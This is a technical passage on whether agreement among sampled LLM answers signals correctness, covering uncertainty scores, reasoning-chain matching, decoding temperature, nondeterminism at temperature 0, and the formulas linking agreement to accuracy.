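In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 ways to score a model's confidence from its text output alone. In their main tests, they gave four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, 500 questions from each of three open-ended question sets. Most of the agreement scores used five samples per question. They judged each score by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for guessing.

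Lin and colleagues' degree-matrix score, which averages entailment, reached 78.2%. Averaging embedding cosines gave 76.5%, and semantic entropy gave 76.1%. Entailment beat cosines in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, but its average lead was under two points. Wang and Zhang suggest that entailment does better because two answers can have similar embeddings and still conflict on a name or date. The best result, 82.6%, came from a method that combines agreement between answers with the model's stated confidence under several differently worded prompts.

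### Matching step by step

Software can compare the reasoning itself by splitting each chain into steps and looking for counterparts in the other chain. In COTA, one of the methods that Wang and Zhang tested, two steps are counterparts if they entail each other. The agreement between two chains is the fraction of all their steps that have a counterpart.

Each of the three chains for Henry's problem contains an intermediate result and an answer. In Chain 1, 40 miles remain after the first stop, and the stops are 25 miles apart. In Chain 2, the second stop is at mile 45, and the stops are 25 miles apart. In Chain 3, 40 miles remain after the first stop, and the stops are 40 miles apart.

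| Pair of chains | Same final answer | Fraction of steps with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The two rules give the same average agreement but distribute it differently across the pairs of chains. When compared by steps, chain 1 is as close to the faulty chain 3 as to the correct chain 2.

Perhaps for this reason, COTA had an AUROC of 69.8%, lower than that of any of the eleven scores that compare sampled answers. Wang and Zhang think its test is too strict, because chains that support the same conclusion can differ in their individual steps. COTA also compares each sampled chain only with a single reference chain, so it uses fewer of the available pairs.

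Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, use step-by-step comparison more selectively. They measure the agreement of answers separately, and then ask how similar the reasoning is among the chains that reached the modal answer. First they break each chain into an ordered list of claims. The distance between two claims is

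$$d_c(c, c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\right]$$

where $p(c \Rightarrow c')$ is the probability, according to a language-inference model, that the first claim entails the second. Software then pairs up the claims of two chains, keeping them in order, so as to make the total distance as small as possible. A claim without a partner adds 1 to the total. Dividing by the number of claims in the longer chain gives a distance *d* between 0 and 1. For the *k* chains with the modal answer, the stability of the reasoning is

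$$D_R = 1 - \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(r_i, r_j)$$

This is graded agreement again, restricted to chains with the same answer. In the example, 25 is the modal answer, so only chains 1 and 2 count. Their final claims are the same, so the distance between them is 0. Their intermediate claims do not entail each other when read on their own, so the distance between those is about 1. Dividing the total of 1 by two claims gives *d* = 0.5 and $D_R$ = 0.5.

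A chain that jumped straight to "the stops are 25 miles apart" would also be at a distance of 0.5 from chain 1, because one of chain 1's two claims would have no match. $D_R$ therefore can't distinguish a different method from a skipped step. A low value also doesn't mean that anything is wrong, since both chains here are valid. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that two distinct proofs can support the same answer, but they still multiply $D_R$ into an overall score, alongside measures of whether the steps are valid, whether the answer follows from them and whether the answers agree. A model that solves a problem correctly by a different method each time would therefore get a lower score. How much this matters in practice is unknown, because they have published the design and a plan to test it on two maths benchmarks, but no results.

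### Whether shared answers imply shared reasoning

Another way to compare two chains is to ask a language model whether their reasoning is alike. The judge model receives the problem, both chains and instructions about what to ignore, and returns a yes or no or a rating. Unlike the step-matching rules, it could recognise that chains 1 and 2 do the same subtraction in a different order. But its judgments depend on its ability and leniency, and they may change from run to run, as Haldar and Hockenmaier found.

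Liu and colleagues tested whether chains that reach the same wrong answer also make the same reasoning error. They sampled 32 chains for each problem in six mathematics competitions and grouped the incorrect chains by answer. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then decided whether the two chains in a pair failed because of the same logical error, ignoring differences in wording and notation. It judged pairs with the same wrong answer and pairs with different wrong answers. On 94% of the 127 problems that allowed the comparison, chains with the same wrong answer were more likely to share an error than chains with different wrong answers. They also tended to share more three-word phrases.

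One of their examples shows how this happens. The problem asks for the sum of all radii at which a circle with a given centre touches a parabola. The radii are 9 and 41, so the answer is 50. All 32 chains found the two underlying distances, but nine kept only the radius 9 and four kept only 41. Another six answered 0 because they allowed a negative radius that cancelled the positive one. Even here, the match between answers and reasoning is close but not perfect, since some of the chains that answered 0 worked from the radius 9 and others from 41.

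The 94% is the share of problems on which a shared answer made a shared error more likely, not the probability that two chains with the same wrong answer share an error. The comparison required at least two different wrong answers per problem, so it excluded every problem on which all the wrong samples gave the same answer, where agreement is most misleading. If the judge's input showed that two chains had reached the same answer, this may also have made the judge more likely to report the same error in both.

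Matching correct answers are a poorer guide to whether the reasoning agrees, because several valid lines of reasoning may lead to the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same questions in seven languages and compared each model's chains for pairs of languages in which it answered correctly. They used sentence embeddings to match each step with the most similar step in the other chain and measure how similar they were. They also calculated the cosine similarity between the two complete responses.

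Step similarity averaged between 0.50 and 0.63, depending on the model and benchmark, while whole-text cosine similarity averaged between 0.77 and 0.86. The scales aren't directly comparable, so rankings are more informative. Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-text similarity, 52% to 67% were not in the top quarter by step similarity. That figure would be 75% if the two measures were unrelated, so high whole-text similarity is only weak evidence that the steps match.

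Human ratings matched the step-based measure better than the whole-text cosine. Bilingual annotators rated how equivalent the reasoning was in 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Their ratings correlated with step similarity at 0.37 and 0.44, but with the whole-text cosine at −0.07 and 0.03. A judge model given the same instructions matched the human ratings less closely than the step-based measure did, and it never used the label "substantially different".

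Some of this divergence comes from the change of language. The researchers also reworded questions in English and compared pairs of English chains. For 272 of 337 questions, the steps in these pairs were more similar than those in pairs of English and other-language chains. But the two measures still disagreed, with 41% to 60% of the English pairs in the top quarter by whole-text similarity falling outside the top quarter by step similarity. The study never repeated an identical prompt, so it can't show how much chains vary through sampling alone.

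Sun and colleagues also tested whether differences in reasoning can reveal a shared mistake. Among 11,401 pairs that agreed on an answer, 225 agreed on a wrong one. The quarter of pairs with the least similar steps contained 44% of these shared errors, compared with 29% for the quarter with the lowest whole-text cosine and 25% expected by chance. Step similarity could therefore help a reviewer decide what to check first, but only about 3.5% of the pairs in its lowest quarter were wrong, against 2% overall. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared questions of equal difficulty, because chains diverge more on hard questions and shared errors are more common there.

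### Agreement on text and on actions

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied whole-text similarity to medical diagnosis in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*. They had GPT-4 answer each of 518 questions based on the US medical licensing exam 100 times under each of five prompts, which asked for different styles of reasoning. For each question and prompt, they removed filler words, embedded the responses with a model trained on clinical text, averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs and rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1.

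Under four of the five prompts, this repeatability score did not differ significantly between questions GPT-4 diagnosed correctly and those it got wrong. For the fifth prompt, which asked for intuitive reasoning from symptoms and signs, the researchers report a link between accuracy and a different score, which measures how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are rather than how similar its texts are.

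Agreement on the diagnosis may still be related to accuracy despite this finding. A hundred responses about one patient will mention the same symptoms and tests even if they name different diseases, so the cosine similarity of the whole texts may barely change when the diagnosis does. The correctness labels also came from an earlier study's GPT-4 outputs. A question labeled "wrong" might have received a correct diagnosis in most of the new runs, which would obscure any real relationship.

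The record of an AI agent's run includes actions as well as text, and actions are easier to compare. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out each of 19 office tasks ten times, using simulated tools such as email, calendars and contacts. He compared the runs at three levels. He measured the distance between two runs' tool sequences as the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. If one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the lookup, the distance is 1/3 and the similarity 0.67. He compared the arguments, such as dates and search terms, using the Jaccard index, and required an exact match for the final message to the user.

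The average similarity was 0.87 for tools and 0.69 for arguments, while fewer than 5% of final messages matched. The same agents therefore look very consistent or almost completely inconsistent, depending on the rule. Only agreement on tools predicted success. When the tool similarity for a model on a task was at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Agreement on arguments had a correlation of 0.12 with success, which was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that most differences in arguments are harmless, such as writing "alice" for "Alice" in a search that ignores capital letters.

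The scoring explains part of this contrast. A run counted as correct only if it used every required tool, so an agent that sometimes left one out scored lower on both consistency and accuracy. The checks on arguments were looser. They covered only key arguments and accepted anything that matched an expected pattern, so variation in the wording of an email was very unlikely to lower the success rate, even if it would have mattered to the recipient.

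## Agreement under greedy and sampled decoding

Under any rule for matching samples, A also depends on how the software picks each token. The same model can score 1 on a question under one decoding setting and about 0.5 under another.

### How temperature changes agreement

Before each choice, the model gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a raw score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax function divides these scores by the temperature T and turns them into probabilities:

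$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the top token takes most of the probability. A high temperature narrows them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent that chooses its next action with a single token. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing the request. One token settles the whole action here, so the sum of the squared probabilities is A:

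| Temperature | Look up | Escalate | Ask | Refuse | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software treats it as a request for greedy decoding.

Many systems also use a setting called top-p, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. It keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, a top-p of 0.8 leaves only the first two actions and raises A from 0.47 to 0.63. A top-p of 0.6 leaves only the first, so A is 1 even though the temperature is still 1.

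The order of applying temperature and removing unlikely tokens also affects A. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang software applies temperature first, while llama.cpp removes unlikely tokens first. With a temperature of 2 and a top-p of 0.8, the customer-service agent would have an A of 0.37 with temperature first and 0.54 with token removal first.

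### The greedy answer and the modal answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so if the computation produces the same scores each time, the model writes the same text each time and A is 1 on every question. This holds whether the top token has a probability of 0.99 or has 0.34 against 0.33 for each of two others. Ten identical greedy answers therefore give no more information about the model's confidence than one does. If greedy answers to the same question differ, something in the computation changed between runs.

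The greedy answer may not be the answer that sampling gives most often. For example, a model might have three possible first steps on a problem. One has a probability of 0.40 and leads to answer X. The other two, with probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, both lead to answer Y. Greedy decoding takes the most probable first step and gives X every time. Sampling at temperature 1 gives Y 60% of the time, and pairwise agreement A is 0.40² + 0.60² = 0.52.

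Changing the temperature raises each of the three probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. If the rest of each chain follows with certainty, the results are:

| Temperature | Share of X | Share of Y | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

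As temperature rises, agreement falls at first and then rises slightly, because a high temperature makes the three steps almost equally likely and two of them lead to Y. So a higher temperature doesn't always lower agreement on the final answer, even though it always spreads out the choice of a single token. The most common answer also changes from X at low temperatures to Y at high ones.

A real model's greedy answer can differ just as sharply from its sampled answers. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a word problem about a boy whose parents have paid $60 for ten karate classes and will not pay again if the cost works out at more than $10 per class attended. He must attend six, so he can miss four. The small model Qwen2-7B-Instruct answered 4 under greedy decoding, but 89% of its 128 samples were wrong, with answers such as 1, 9 and 16. The greedy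 answer was correct, but the reasoning behind it was flawed. The model calculated that a class costs $6 and subtracted that 6 from 10, which happens to give the right number. Repeating greedy decoding would have shown perfect agreement on an answer that the model gave in only about one sample in nine.

### Ten runs at temperature 0

Commercial systems often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. In *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent ChatGPT each of 829 programming problems five times and found that temperature 0 reduced the variation between programs but did not eliminate it.

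The standard reference on the subject, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024), tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama 3 and Mixtral-8x7B on eight multiple-choice tasks. Four were from BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and four from MMLU (exam questions). The researchers set the temperature to 0 and top-p to 1, fixed the random seed, and ran every task ten times, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They then calculated how often all ten runs gave the same extracted answer, and how often they produced identical text.

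College mathematics, with 100 questions, was among the least stable tasks. These are the results with examples in the prompt:

| Model | Median accuracy | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Right in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 89% | 76% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 50% | 0% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.5% | 25% | 0% | 22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.5% | 22% | 0% | 4% |
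| Mixtral-8x7B | 31.5% | 7% | 0% | 3% |

GPT-4o never wrote the same text all ten times for any question, and it gave the same answer all ten times on only half of them. GPT-3.5 was far more repeatable but far less accurate. It gave the same wrong answer all ten times on 55 of the 100 questions, compared with six for GPT-4o. These counts are the unanimity rate for answers minus the last column.

Answers on other tasks were much more consistent. On a puzzle about whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point, GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions, although its text matched on only 46%. Across all tasks and models, longer outputs were associated with lower unanimity in both answers and text. This may explain why GPT-3.5 was so consistent on college mathematics. Its text was identical on three-quarters of the questions, so it was probably writing very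 little. More accurate models also tended to be more consistent when the prompt included examples, although GPT-3.5 on college mathematics was an exception.

The total score varied less than the individual answers, but a model's best and worst runs still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tasks. The study also reports a 72-point gap for Mixtral on college mathematics. That figure is the difference between the share of questions Mixtral got right at least once (75%) and the share it got right every time (3%), and no single run scored that high or that low.

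Atil and colleagues could not inspect the hosted services, but when they ran Llama-3-8B on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimisations, its output was the same every time. This suggests that the variation came from how the services ran the models.

### Why the computation varies

Horace He explained the main reason greedy decoding can give different outputs for the same prompt in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

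The operations a model uses to produce text generally add numbers in a fixed order as long as the batch size stays the same. He points out that repeating one matrix multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. This counts against a common explanation for why greedy decoding gives varying outputs, which was that the parallel parts of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order on each run.

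A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size varies with how busy the server is. GPU programs add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes because this makes better use of the hardware. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits at different times.

Most of these differences are too small to matter, but they can reverse a near-tie. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recipe that "calls for sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can put "butter" ahead. Every later token then depends on different preceding text, so the two outputs may have little in common by the end.

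Horace He measured how much greedy decoding varies by asking Qwen3-235B to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Two outputs picked at random would match exactly less than 8% of the time, although the first difference wasn't a factual disagreement, since Queens is part of New York City.

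The solution is to make the computation batch-invariant, which means adding up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. He did this for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the three operations that involve long sums. Attention, the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, was the hardest. GPU programs often split a long text into pieces to process in parallel, and they usually change the size of the pieces with the load. He kept the size fixed. All 1,000 texts about Feynman were then identical.

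Making inference deterministic slows it down. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds in the normal mode and 55 in the deterministic mode, which fell to 42 after Horace He improved the attention step. Other engineers have since added deterministic inference to their software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of 50 trials each, in which the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

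Users of a commercial service usually can't switch on such a mode. Their outputs also vary because successive requests are likely to reach different GPUs, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out.

Agreement at temperature 0 is somewhat related to confidence, because rounding mainly affects near-ties. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes, and found that rounding had less effect on short answers and on models whose probabilities are close to 0 or 1. But agreement at temperature 0 is a poor measure of uncertainty, because a choice with a probability of 0.55 against 0.45 is almost as safe from rounding as one with 0.99, and the amount of disagreement depends partly on how busy the server is.

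Joshi and colleagues object to making determinism the normal goal, because a single fixed output hides how likely the alternatives were. This is a good argument against evaluating models only with greedy decoding, but a weaker one against batch-invariant computation, which can be combined with random sampling. If the software also records the random seed, a researcher can sample from the full distribution and still reproduce every draw.

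### Comparing accuracy and agreement across settings

Song and colleagues compared greedy decoding with up to 128 samples per question at temperature 1. On the word problems of GSM8K, greedy decoding beat the average sample for all seven models in their main comparison. The gap was 0.7 points for GPT-4 Turbo and 11.5 for Qwen2-7B. It was larger on programming problems, where Llama-3-8B scored 58.5% with greedy decoding and 31.8% with sampling. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the two methods differed by at most three points.

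These figures are consistent with the success of majority voting, because the sampled scores are averages over single samples, and a vote can score higher than the average of the samples it combines.

Agreement can fall much faster than accuracy as the temperature rises. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Here are some of their results on a corrected version of MMLU:

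| Model | Temperature | Accuracy | Consistently answered | Correct among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.3 | 64.5% | 79% | 73% |
| | 1.0 | 61.6% | 50% | 86% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.3 | 48.5% | 74% | 55% |
| | 1.0 | 46.5% | 34% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 98% | 81% |
| | 1.0 | 80.5% | 94% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.3 | 82.6% | 96% | 84% |
| | 1.0 | 82.3% | 87% | 88% |

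For the small models, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy by only two or three points but reduced the number of consistently answered questions by a third or more. The answers that stayed consistent were more likely to be right. Nine matching answers out of ten are therefore stronger evidence of correctness at temperature 1 than at 0.3, where even a weakly preferred answer can appear in nearly every sample.

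Raising the temperature is less effective at breaking up consistent errors in the larger models. Llama-3.3-70B consistently gave a wrong answer on 18% of all questions at temperature 0.3 and on 16% at temperature 1.0. Most of these wrong answers were so probable that the model kept giving them even at the higher temperature.

Output length may matter more than temperature. Pinhanez and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B answered 98% of questions consistently at temperature 1. Atil and colleagues found that the same model was unanimous on between 7% and 85% of questions at temperature 0, depending on the task. The criteria, questions and hardware differed, so the comparison is rough. But Pinhanez and colleagues had their models give the letter first and stopped most of them after three tokens, so the samples had very little text in which to diverge.

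*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports comparable figures from a check on models that write out their reasoning. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.7% with greedy decoding and averaged 60.0% across three samples at temperature 0.6. The three samples gave the same answer on 75% of problems. Given the 60.0% average, all three can have been correct on at most 60% of problems, so they must have agreed on a wrong answer on at least 15%. On a set of logic problems, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning) scored 97.2% with sampling and 95.0% with greedy decoding, and all three samples agreed on 93% of problems.

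### Reasoning models and the case against greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, models trained to write long reasoning chains can get stuck repeating the same text until they run out of tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open reasoning models on competition mathematics at temperatures from 0 to 1, with 20 responses per problem at each setting. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses and a 32B one in 37%. Looping decreased as the temperature rose. It was more common on hard problems, so greedy decoding is least reliable on problems that need the most reasoning.

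Part of the explanation from Pipis and colleagues resembles the example of answers X and Y. At many points in a chain, a model can either take a useful new step or do something easy, such as restating a fact. Suppose there are *n* equally common situations, each with its own correct new step, and that in the training text the correct step comes next with probability 1 − p and the easy one with probability p. They prove that a model that can't tell the situations apart fits the training text best by giving probability p to the easy step and (1 − p)/n to each of the n new steps. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy step has a probability of 0.30 and each new step has 0.14. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, even though the new steps have a combined probability of 0.70, and does so again if the next point in the chain looks much the same.

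Sampling lets the model escape a loop but doesn't correct the probabilities that caused it. Pipis and colleagues found that even at higher temperatures, small distilled models still wrote much longer reasoning chains than their teacher, and they regard raising the temperature as a stopgap.

Greedy accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a reasoning model can do, because greedy decoding can leave the model stuck in a loop. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026), greedy and sampled accuracy were within 1.7 points of each other for Qwen2.5-Math but 12 to 18 points apart for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, because greedy decoding made it repeat itself endlessly. Its greedy scores also varied much more between copies trained with different random seeds. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller gap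 for a heavily compressed Qwen3-32B. Moving from greedy decoding to temperature 0.6 raised its accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and reduced the share of looping responses from 28.8% to 18.0%. An 8B model compressed in the same way had 16–17% accuracy under both settings.

Too high a temperature can also reduce accuracy. Roush and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on programming problems that require long reasoning. It scored between 61% and 64% at temperatures up to 1, regardless of the rule for removing unlikely tokens. At 1.3, it fell to 51% with a top-p of 0.95 but stayed at 63% with four stricter rules.

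Developers of reasoning models usually recommend a temperature between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Pipis and colleagues cite the official pages for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen's QwQ-32B, which advise keeping the temperature high enough to avoid loops.

Some providers don't let users choose between greedy and sampled decoding. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) checked which of the models in his experiment apply the temperature setting. Several open models do, including DeepSeek V3.2, Gemma 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, as do Anthropic's Claude models when their separate thinking mode is off. OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models don't support it, and a request sent directly to OpenAI with a temperature returns an error. DeepSeek's service accepts the setting for R1 but ignores it. OpenRouter, a gateway that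 passes requests to many providers, accepted a temperature of 1.5 for GPT-5.5 and returned a normal answer with no warning that the setting had no effect.

This affects how to interpret his own results, which are among the broadest recent measurements at a requested temperature of 0. He gave 38 models 60 graduate-level economics problems in four versions each and ran every version five times. His consistency score, which is 1 when all five answers match and drops by 0.2 for each change of answer, averaged between 0.86 and 0.88. If he counted changes from one run to the next, about 82% to 85% of consecutive answers matched. The average over all 38 models mixes two kinds of disagreement. A changed answer from Gemma or Claude reflects instability in the computation, while one from GPT-5.5 or R1 reflects ordinary sampling at a temperature the provider chose. In a pilot, R1 changed its answer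 on about one problem version in five.

Agreement can also stay nearly constant while accuracy drops. In the experiment, two of the four versions of each problem contained an irrelevant passage, which lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points but hardly changed average consistency.

### What to report with an agreement figure

To interpret any value of A, readers need to know the temperature and top-p, and whether the provider actually applied them. If the provider chose its own settings, the report should say that they are unknown instead of giving the requested values. The provider's name and the dates of the runs matter even for an open model. Akimitsu notes that some companies run these models at reduced numerical precision to save money, and that OpenRouter spreads requests for one model across several companies by default. Reports of unanimity rates must also include the number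 of runs per question, because the rates fall as that number grows.

A report should also state the share of questions on which the greedy answer matches the most common sampled answer. This matters because researchers often measure accuracy with greedy decoding and agreement with sampling. In the example of X and Y, they would be grading X but measuring agreement among samples in which the answer is mostly Y.

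The match rate is more reliable for a whole benchmark than for a single question. With ten samples of the X-and-Y problem, Y would be the more common answer only 63% of the time, X would be 17% of the time, and the two would tie the other 20%. Ties need a stated rule, such as counting them separately. If the provider ignores the temperature setting, there is no greedy answer to compare, and the report should list the match rate as unavailable.

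## How agreement and accuracy are linked mathematically

A question's answer distribution determines both its average pairwise agreement (A) and its accuracy (p). Agreement depends on both p and how often wrong answers match each other, so A alone doesn't determine p.

### Two ways for samples to match

Suppose a question has one correct answer and a model answers it twice. Both answers are correct with probability p², and then they match. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and then they match only if they are the same wrong answer. The probability that two independently drawn wrong answers are identical is the *wrong-answer collision* (w). A right answer never matches a wrong one, so

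$$A = p^2 + (1-p)^2 w$$

The first term is agreement on the correct answer, and the second is agreement on a wrong answer. If wrong answer *a* has probability $q_a$, its share of the wrong answers is $q_a/(1-p)$, and $w$ is the sum of the squares of these shares. $w$ is 1 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time it errs, and $1/k$ if its errors are spread evenly over $k$ wrong answers.

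In Henry's problem, the true probabilities are 0.6 for 25, 0.3 for 40 and 0.1 for 45. Since 25 is correct, w is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and A is 0.36 + 0.16 × 0.625 = 0.46. If 40 were the correct answer, A would still be 0.46, but 0.09 of it would come from correct pairs and 0.37 from repeated errors.

The formula assumes that samples are independent once the question is fixed. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) checked this with released answers from a small Llama model, which had attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. The success rate on a given problem varied between sessions hardly more than chance would produce, with an estimated correlation of about 0.0007.

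When there is only one possible wrong answer, w is 1 and A is the same for p and 1 − p. A model that answers "yes" nine times in ten therefore has an agreement of 0.82 whether "yes" is right (p = 0.9, A = 0.81 + 0.01) or wrong (p = 0.1, A = 0.01 + 0.81). Agreement can also fall as a model improves. If accuracy on such a question rises from 0.1 to 0.5, A drops from 0.82 to 0.50, and it rises again only when accuracy exceeds 0.5. In general, A is lowest at p = w/(1 + w), which is 0.25 for a four-option question with evenly spread errors.

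Solving the formula for p shows when the ambiguity disappears:

$$p = \frac{w \pm \sqrt{A(1+w) - w}}{1+w}$$

If A is greater than w, the smaller solution is negative, so p must equal the larger one. Errors alone could not produce that much agreement. For example, if w = 1/3 and A = 0.5, p must be about 0.68. But w differs between questions, and measuring it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

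*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) works through the symmetry for pairs of binary answers to two presentations of the same problem. Let R be the share of pairs with both answers right, D the share with both wrong, and U the share with one right and one wrong. Agreement is R + D, while average accuracy is R + U/2. If agreement is 0.90, U is 0.10, and accuracy could be anything from 0.05 to 0.95. If accuracy is also known, R and D can be calculated. For example, if accuracy is 0.70, both answers are right in 65% of pairs and both are wrong in 25%.

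### What low agreement rules out

The second term of the formula can't be negative, so A is at least p², and therefore

$$p \le \sqrt{A}$$

If A is 0.25, accuracy is at most 0.5. A model can't be 90% accurate on a question unless A is at least 0.81. The bound also holds for benchmark averages, because the average of p² is never less than the square of the average p.

A sets no matching lower bound on p, which can be 0 even when A is 1. The upper bound can also be loose. GPT-4 scored about 81% on the radiation exam, although its A of at most 0.91 allowed an accuracy of up to 95%. The limit is tighter when a question has few options. With four options, A = 0.25 means that all four answers are equally likely, so p is exactly 0.25, whereas the general bound allows up to 0.5.

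Patwardhan, Vaidya and Kundu (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis of LLMs*, state the same relationship in words: accuracy implies consistency, so inconsistency implies inaccuracy, but consistency does not imply accuracy. This is right when a question has one correct answer and the software recognises every form of it. It doesn't apply to their own experiment, which scores the similarity of wording in answers to cybersecurity interview questions, because two correct explanations of cryptography may share few words. Likewise, a model asked to name any prime number could be right every time and still have an A close to zero.

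High agreement can prove that the modal answer is right, but only with an assumption about the errors. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) assumes that no single wrong answer accounts for more than 1/L of a model's errors on a question. Any wrong answer then has a probability of at most 1/L, so an answer with a higher probability must be correct. The threshold is 1/2 if L is 2 and 1/3 if L is 3. If L is 1, all the errors may be the same wrong answer, and no level of agreement is enough.

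One proposal is to measure L on questions with known answers and apply the resulting threshold to other questions. In tests of this proposal, three vision-language models answered questions about charts drawn in several styles. For questions whose modal answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which implies thresholds of roughly 0.67 to 0.75. But a median is a poor basis for a guarantee, since up to half of those questions have a lower L and need a higher threshold.

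### Agreement as the absence of variance

The distinction between random and systematic error can be stated exactly for answers that are not numbers. We can write each answer as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position of the answer given. If the possible answers to Henry's problem are 25, 40 and 45, then 25 becomes (1, 0, 0) and 40 becomes (0, 1, 0). The squared distance between two answers is 1 + 1 = 2 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. A sample is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected squared distance from the correct answer is 2(1 − p).

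Averaging the vectors over infinitely many samples gives the answer distribution itself, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in this case. Squared bias is the squared distance from this average to the correct answer, and variance is the expected squared distance from a sample to the average. Every one-hot vector has a squared length of 1 and the average has a squared length of $\sum_a q_a^2$, which is A, so the variance is 1 − A. The squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ for the correct answer's position plus $(1-p)^2w$ for all the others, which comes to 1 − 2p + A. Together they make up the expected error:

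$$\underbrace{2(1-p)}_{\text{expected error}} = \underbrace{(1 - 2p + A)}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{(1-A)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here is the split for Henry's problem, depending on which answer is correct:

| Correct answer | p | Expected error | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
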